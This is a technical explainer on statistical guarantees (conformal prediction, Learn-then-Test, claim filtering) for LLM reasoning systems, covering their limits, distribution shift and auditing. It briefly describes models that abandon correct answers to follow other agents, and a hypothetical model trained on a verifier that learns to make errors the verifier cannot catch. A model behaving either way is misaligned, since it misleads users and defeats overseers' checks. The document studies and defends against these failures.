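The guarantee is an average over problems, so coverage can be poor for some users even when the thresholds pass calibration. Suppose a system's answer sets contain a correct answer for 96% of the easiest four fifths of problems and 66% of the hardest fifth. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. But someone who sends only hard problems gets a set without a correct answer about one time in three.

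### Risk on long traces and hard problems

CROP's 5% limit on errors in the kept part of a trace hides the same unevenness. The rate was nearly twice the limit on traces with ten or more steps, and Cheung and colleagues also found that it rose with difficulty on Arithmetic, where each problem has a complexity level:

| Complexity level | Traces with an error | Traces with an error in the kept part | Share of steps kept |
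| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.5–5.0% | 2.3% | about 99% |
| 5 | 3.5–5.0% | 2.2% | about 99% |
| 7 | 11.3% | 5.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 94.7% |

At every difficulty level, the kept part included an error in roughly half of the erroneous traces. The risk therefore rose mainly because more traces contained errors on harder problems. A higher error rate also partly explains the greater risk for long traces, 27.4% of which contained an error, compared with about 11% to 14% of shorter ones.

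Ideally, every problem would have its own 90% guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews proofs that no useful method can promise this without assumptions about the data. When the outcome is a number, for example, the prediction sets would need infinite expected length at almost every input with zero probability of recurring. A calibration sample almost never contains the new problem, so the data cannot rule out an unusual answer to it. A method that works for every possible distribution has to allow for all such answers.

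A weaker goal is 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of problems. A user can achieve this by requiring 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of all problems are then misses, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the problems, the miss rate there is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the goal must hold for every possible subgroup of that size. For sampled answers, 99.5% is usually above the coverage ceiling.

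### Calibrating by group

The task becomes feasible when the user names the groups in advance. The user sorts the calibration problems by topic, source or trace length, and computes a separate threshold for each group. The system must be able to identify the group before anyone grades the output, which rules out groups such as "traces with an early error".

Each group then needs its own calibration sample. If a user divides 500 problems into five equal groups, the standard deviation of coverage at α = 0.1 rises from 1.3 percentage points for the whole sample to 3.0 for each group. With δ = 0.05, Learn-then-Test allows 38 failures in the whole sample, but only 3 in each group of 100, or 15 in total, when the five tests share that δ.

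Group calibration also makes the answer sets less useful where the model is weak. In the opening example, coverage on the hardest fifth would have to rise from 66% to 90%, which requires larger sets. If the model fails every attempt at more than 10% of those problems, the system will have to abstain on some of them.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, apply a more flexible approach to claim filtering. Their threshold varies with features of the prompt and response, so the groups can overlap:

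1. Choose the features, such as an indicator for each topic.
2. For each calibration response, find the lowest threshold that removes all false claims. This is its score.
3. Fit a threshold that is a weighted sum of the features, using quantile regression. With α = 0.1, the fit charges 0.9 per unit when a score lies above the threshold and 0.1 per unit when it lies below, which places about 90% of the scores below.
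4. Include the new response in the fit with a trial score. Its cutoff is the highest trial score that does not exceed the fitted threshold.

The method is essentially ordinary split conformal prediction when its only feature is a constant. If the features are group indicators and the method includes a small random adjustment, the filtered output contains no false claims with probability exactly 1 − α in every group.

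One test used GPT-3.5-Turbo's short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. The filter could leave up to three false claims in a biography, because the scores did not separate true claims from false ones well enough for a stricter limit. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the popularity of the person's page. The conditional method kept the error rate near the target by retaining more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. It used 5,890 calibration biographies, only about 90 of them from the least-viewed group.

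The same paper's second remedy is to vary the guaranteed probability that a response contains no false claims. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee preserved nearly all of it. The method learns from separate data which probability will keep at least 70% of the claims. It then calibrates the stated probabilities, so that among responses with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claims. This calibration can also hold within each group.

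On medical questions, the stated probabilities mostly ranged from 50% to 85%. They are accurate, but a reader may have little use for a medical answer with a 40% chance of containing a false claim. The experiment used 1,421 examples to train the score and the levels, and another 2,354 for calibration. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the claims by comparing each one with a reference answer, so the probabilities describe agreement with its labels.

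### Moving to a new task

Group calibration cannot help with a kind of problem that is missing from the calibration set. Dong and colleagues tested early-stopping rules for a reasoning system on a new task. They calibrated the rules on one benchmark, with a 5% limit on lost correct answers, then applied them unchanged to another benchmark using the same model.

With a fixed token budget, 18 of 44 benchmark pairs exceeded the limit, with a highest rate of 50.8%. The learned stopping rule, which uses each question's provisional answers, also exceeded it on 18 pairs, with a highest rate of 45.0%, so by this count it was no more robust than the fixed budget.

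Most failures occurred when the calibration task had shorter traces than the new one. In those 22 pairs, the fixed budget exceeded the limit 17 times and the learned rule 16 times. For example, when Qwen3-8B's thresholds moved from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the harder MATH-500, the fixed budget lost 22.6% of questions. In the other direction, the fixed budget exceeded the limit in only one pair and the learned rule in two, but the systems were too cautious. The fixed budget saved 6.7% of tokens on average, while one calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

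Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs, even when the learned rule kept its old classifier. With a Qwen3 model, that rule saved 23.1% of tokens, and retraining the classifier raised this to 28.2%. Recalibration needs at least 59 labelled questions, or 72 if the user chooses between the two methods. With only 25 or 50, no early-stopping rule could pass, so the system returned to full reasoning.

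CROP had a similar problem. When its scoring model and threshold were both fitted on Arithmetic, 14.8% of GSM8K traces had an error in the kept part. When both were fitted on GSM8K, 5.1% of Arithmetic traces did, but the guarantee did not apply.

### Claim filtering under stress

Chen and colleagues tested claim filters on systems that answer using reference documents. They supplied a suitable document for every question, so a failed search could not affect the results. The tasks were biographies, mathematics and questions people had typed into a search engine.

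One test filtered responses from small open models using thresholds set on 50 human-labelled GPT-4 examples. A comparison run used thresholds set on 50 examples from the same model as the test responses. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of outputs without false claims could fall below the target, especially on mathematics and at strict targets. Some scoring methods kept the share above the target, but they retained few true claims and behaved differently with other models. With only 50 calibration examples, chance alone also gives this share a standard deviation of about four percentage points at α = 0.1.

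Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano. The share of outputs without false claims dropped sharply as more claims were replaced. Even a small proportion is a severe test, because a single false claim makes an output fail. If a response has eight true claims and each has a 10% chance of replacement, the response has a 57% chance of containing at least one planted false claim.

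Chen and colleagues then planted false claims in the calibration data too. When the planting rate was 25% in the test data, calibrating with a rate of 10% left the results far below the target, while calibrating with 25% or more brought them up to it. But the thresholds became so strict that many more outputs were empty.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of non-empty outputs and the success rate among them, because an empty output counts as a success. They also measure how often a response that had enough correct information to answer the question still has enough after filtering.

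### Models that follow other agents

Coverage can fall even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (September 2026), Hu and Su calibrated prediction sets for models that answered multiple-choice questions on their own. They then showed the models the same questions with a made-up conversation in which other agents had already answered. The main tests used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

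Coverage fell to 73.9%, below the 90% target, when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer. It rose to about 94% when they disagreed or were all correct. In one illustration, the prediction set includes any option with a probability of at least 0.42. On its own, the model assigns the correct option a probability of 0.55. When the conversation is added to its input, that probability drops to 0.25, so the set no longer includes the correct option.

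Coverage fell most on questions where the model's confidence was already low. For a predictor that averaged the four models, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4% on the tenth of questions just above the confidence cutoff, while overall coverage was still 75.7%. When the misleading answers appeared on only a tenth of the questions, overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 86.0%, but coverage on the affected questions could fall by 40 points, which someone who monitored only the average could easily overlook.

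Larger models did not necessarily maintain coverage better. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 63% for Qwen2.5-32B, while Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%. How often a model switched to the other agents' answer predicted its loss of coverage better than its confidence or accuracy did. Developers can measure this switching rate before deployment.

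Calibrating on questions with the misleading conversations restored overall coverage to 90.0%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only when its set has a single answer would have acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without the misleading agents. These were direct answers scored by token probabilities, so the effect could be larger or smaller for reasoning traces.

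### Reweighting and online recalibration

Reweighting uses the old calibration set but gives more weight to problems that have become more common. Each calibration problem x gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x in live use / probability of x in the calibration data.

The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores, with a share of the weight reserved for the new problem.

If hard problems make up 20% of a calibration set of 500 but 50% of live use, the system from the opening example would have live coverage of only 81% without reweighting. Reweighting corrects this by giving each hard problem a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each easy one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The threshold becomes less stable, though, as if it came from about 320 equally weighted problems.

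Reweighting assumes that only the mix of problems has changed and that the model and grader still work the same way on each problem. It also needs good estimates of the weights and cannot account for a type of problem that is missing from the calibration set. In the conformity study, the questions were the same in both conditions, so every weight was 1 and reweighting changed nothing.

Online recalibration adjusts the system after each graded result. A simple rule updates the working error level a as follows:

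new a = a + γ(α − e),

where e is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. The system recomputes its threshold at the new level before the next problem, and abstains if the level is zero or below. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each error lowers the level by 0.018 and each success raises it by 0.002.

This bounds the long-run error rate without assuming exchangeability. If the level starts at 0.1, it cannot fall below −0.018, because the system makes no errors once the level reaches zero. After 2,000 problems, the error rate is at most 10% + 0.118/(0.02 × 2,000), or about 10.3%, however the problems change.

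The bound still covers only an average, so a cautious month can offset many errors in a later week. It also requires every problem it covers to be graded promptly, which is feasible when software can check the answers but expensive when experts have to read the traces.

Little evidence supports either method on reasoning traces. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Cheung and colleagues tested either one on their transferred systems, and Hu and Su list online methods among the repairs that still need testing. The 44 transfers directly support fresh calibration.

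### How selection undoes a guarantee

A guarantee for all problems does not carry over to a subset chosen afterwards, such as the problems with single-option prediction sets that CP-Router acts on. The user can fix this by applying the same selection rule to the calibration problems and calibrating on those it selects. The rule must be fixed in advance and judge each problem separately.

CROP fails much more often on traces that contain an error than on traces in general. A team that reviews only the traces behind complaints will therefore find failure rates far above 5%, even if the guarantee holds.

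Choosing among several calibrated systems on the same data requires a correction, such as dividing δ among them. This also applies to versions tested over time. Suppose a team tests a new version on the same 500 problems each month and releases any version that passes. To keep the chance of any false pass over a year within 5%, it must divide δ by 12. At α = 0.1, each version may then have at most 32 failures instead of 38. Even this correction fails if developers study the failures and design the next version around them, so a fresh sample is better.

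Training a model to improve the score used for calibration can also break the guarantee. Suppose the limit is 5% of all traces passing the filter with an error. At first, 10% of traces contain an error and the filter misses a quarter of those, so the rate is 2.5%. Developers then train the model to score better on the same step verifier. Only 8% of traces now contain an error, but the model has learned to produce errors that are harder for the verifier to detect. The filter misses three-quarters of them, and the rate rises to 6%. Recalibration would restore the guarantee, but the filter would have to remove more sound traces because the score is now worse at separating them from flawed ones.

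Training the score preserves the average coverage guarantee if calibration uses separate data, but it can reduce coverage for some groups. In a simulation by Cherian and colleagues, a score trained to give small prediction sets while maintaining average coverage had extremely poor coverage on the most variable cases. Training the score with the conditional method avoided this.

### Which models the tests cover

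Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Dong and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the CROP experiments used traces from a Llama-family model. Cherian and colleagues filtered responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chen and colleagues tested open models with up to 117 billion parameters, but included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only to compare unfiltered responses. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

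The proofs apply to any model, but the measured set sizes, token savings and shares of text kept may not hold for a newer one. If a model is wrong on only 2% of problems, a 5% limit lets it return everything, and the guarantee adds little. A useful limit might be 0.5%, for which Learn-then-Test needs at least 598 calibration problems at δ = 0.05, even if none of them is a failure. Users of a newer model should run their own pilot before relying on published figures.

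### An audit of live cases

The most direct check is to grade a random sample of live cases by the same standard used in calibration. The sample should include cases in which the system abstained or returned nothing. If the system stops early, the auditor also has to let the model finish reasoning on the sampled problems. Otherwise, as Dong and colleagues point out, the auditor can't tell whether stopping lost a correct answer.

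The audit must be large enough to detect a failure that matters. The table shows how well different sample sizes distinguish an acceptable 5% error rate from an 8% one. Each alarm level is the lowest that keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

| Cases graded | Failures that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 5% | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
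| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 400 | 28 | 4.8% | 79% |
| 600 | 40 | 4.2% | 90% |

An audit of 100 cases would usually miss the problem. These numbers apply separately to each group the user wants to check, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from long traces and hard problems, then reweight the results to estimate the overall rate. Frequent audits also produce false alarms. With 400 cases a month and a true error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 45%. A second sample can confirm an alarm before the team recalibrates.

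The audit should also record how useful the outputs are. For answer sets, this means the average set size and the abstention rate. For filtered text, it means the share of claims or steps kept, the share of non-empty outputs, and how often the final answer remains after filtering. A system that starts to abstain on half of its problems may stay within its error limit but no longer be useful.

Some changes are reasons to recalibrate without waiting for an audit, including a new model version, prompt, token limit, scoring model, grader or source of problems, or new access to other agents' messages. Between audits, a team can watch quantities that need no labels, such as trace length, score distributions and abstention rates. Longer traces are especially important to watch for in a system that stops reasoning early, because most of the failed transfers were from tasks with short traces to tasks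 with long ones. Until the new calibration is ready, a system that stops early can return to full reasoning, and one that limits wrong answers can abstain or send cases to a person.
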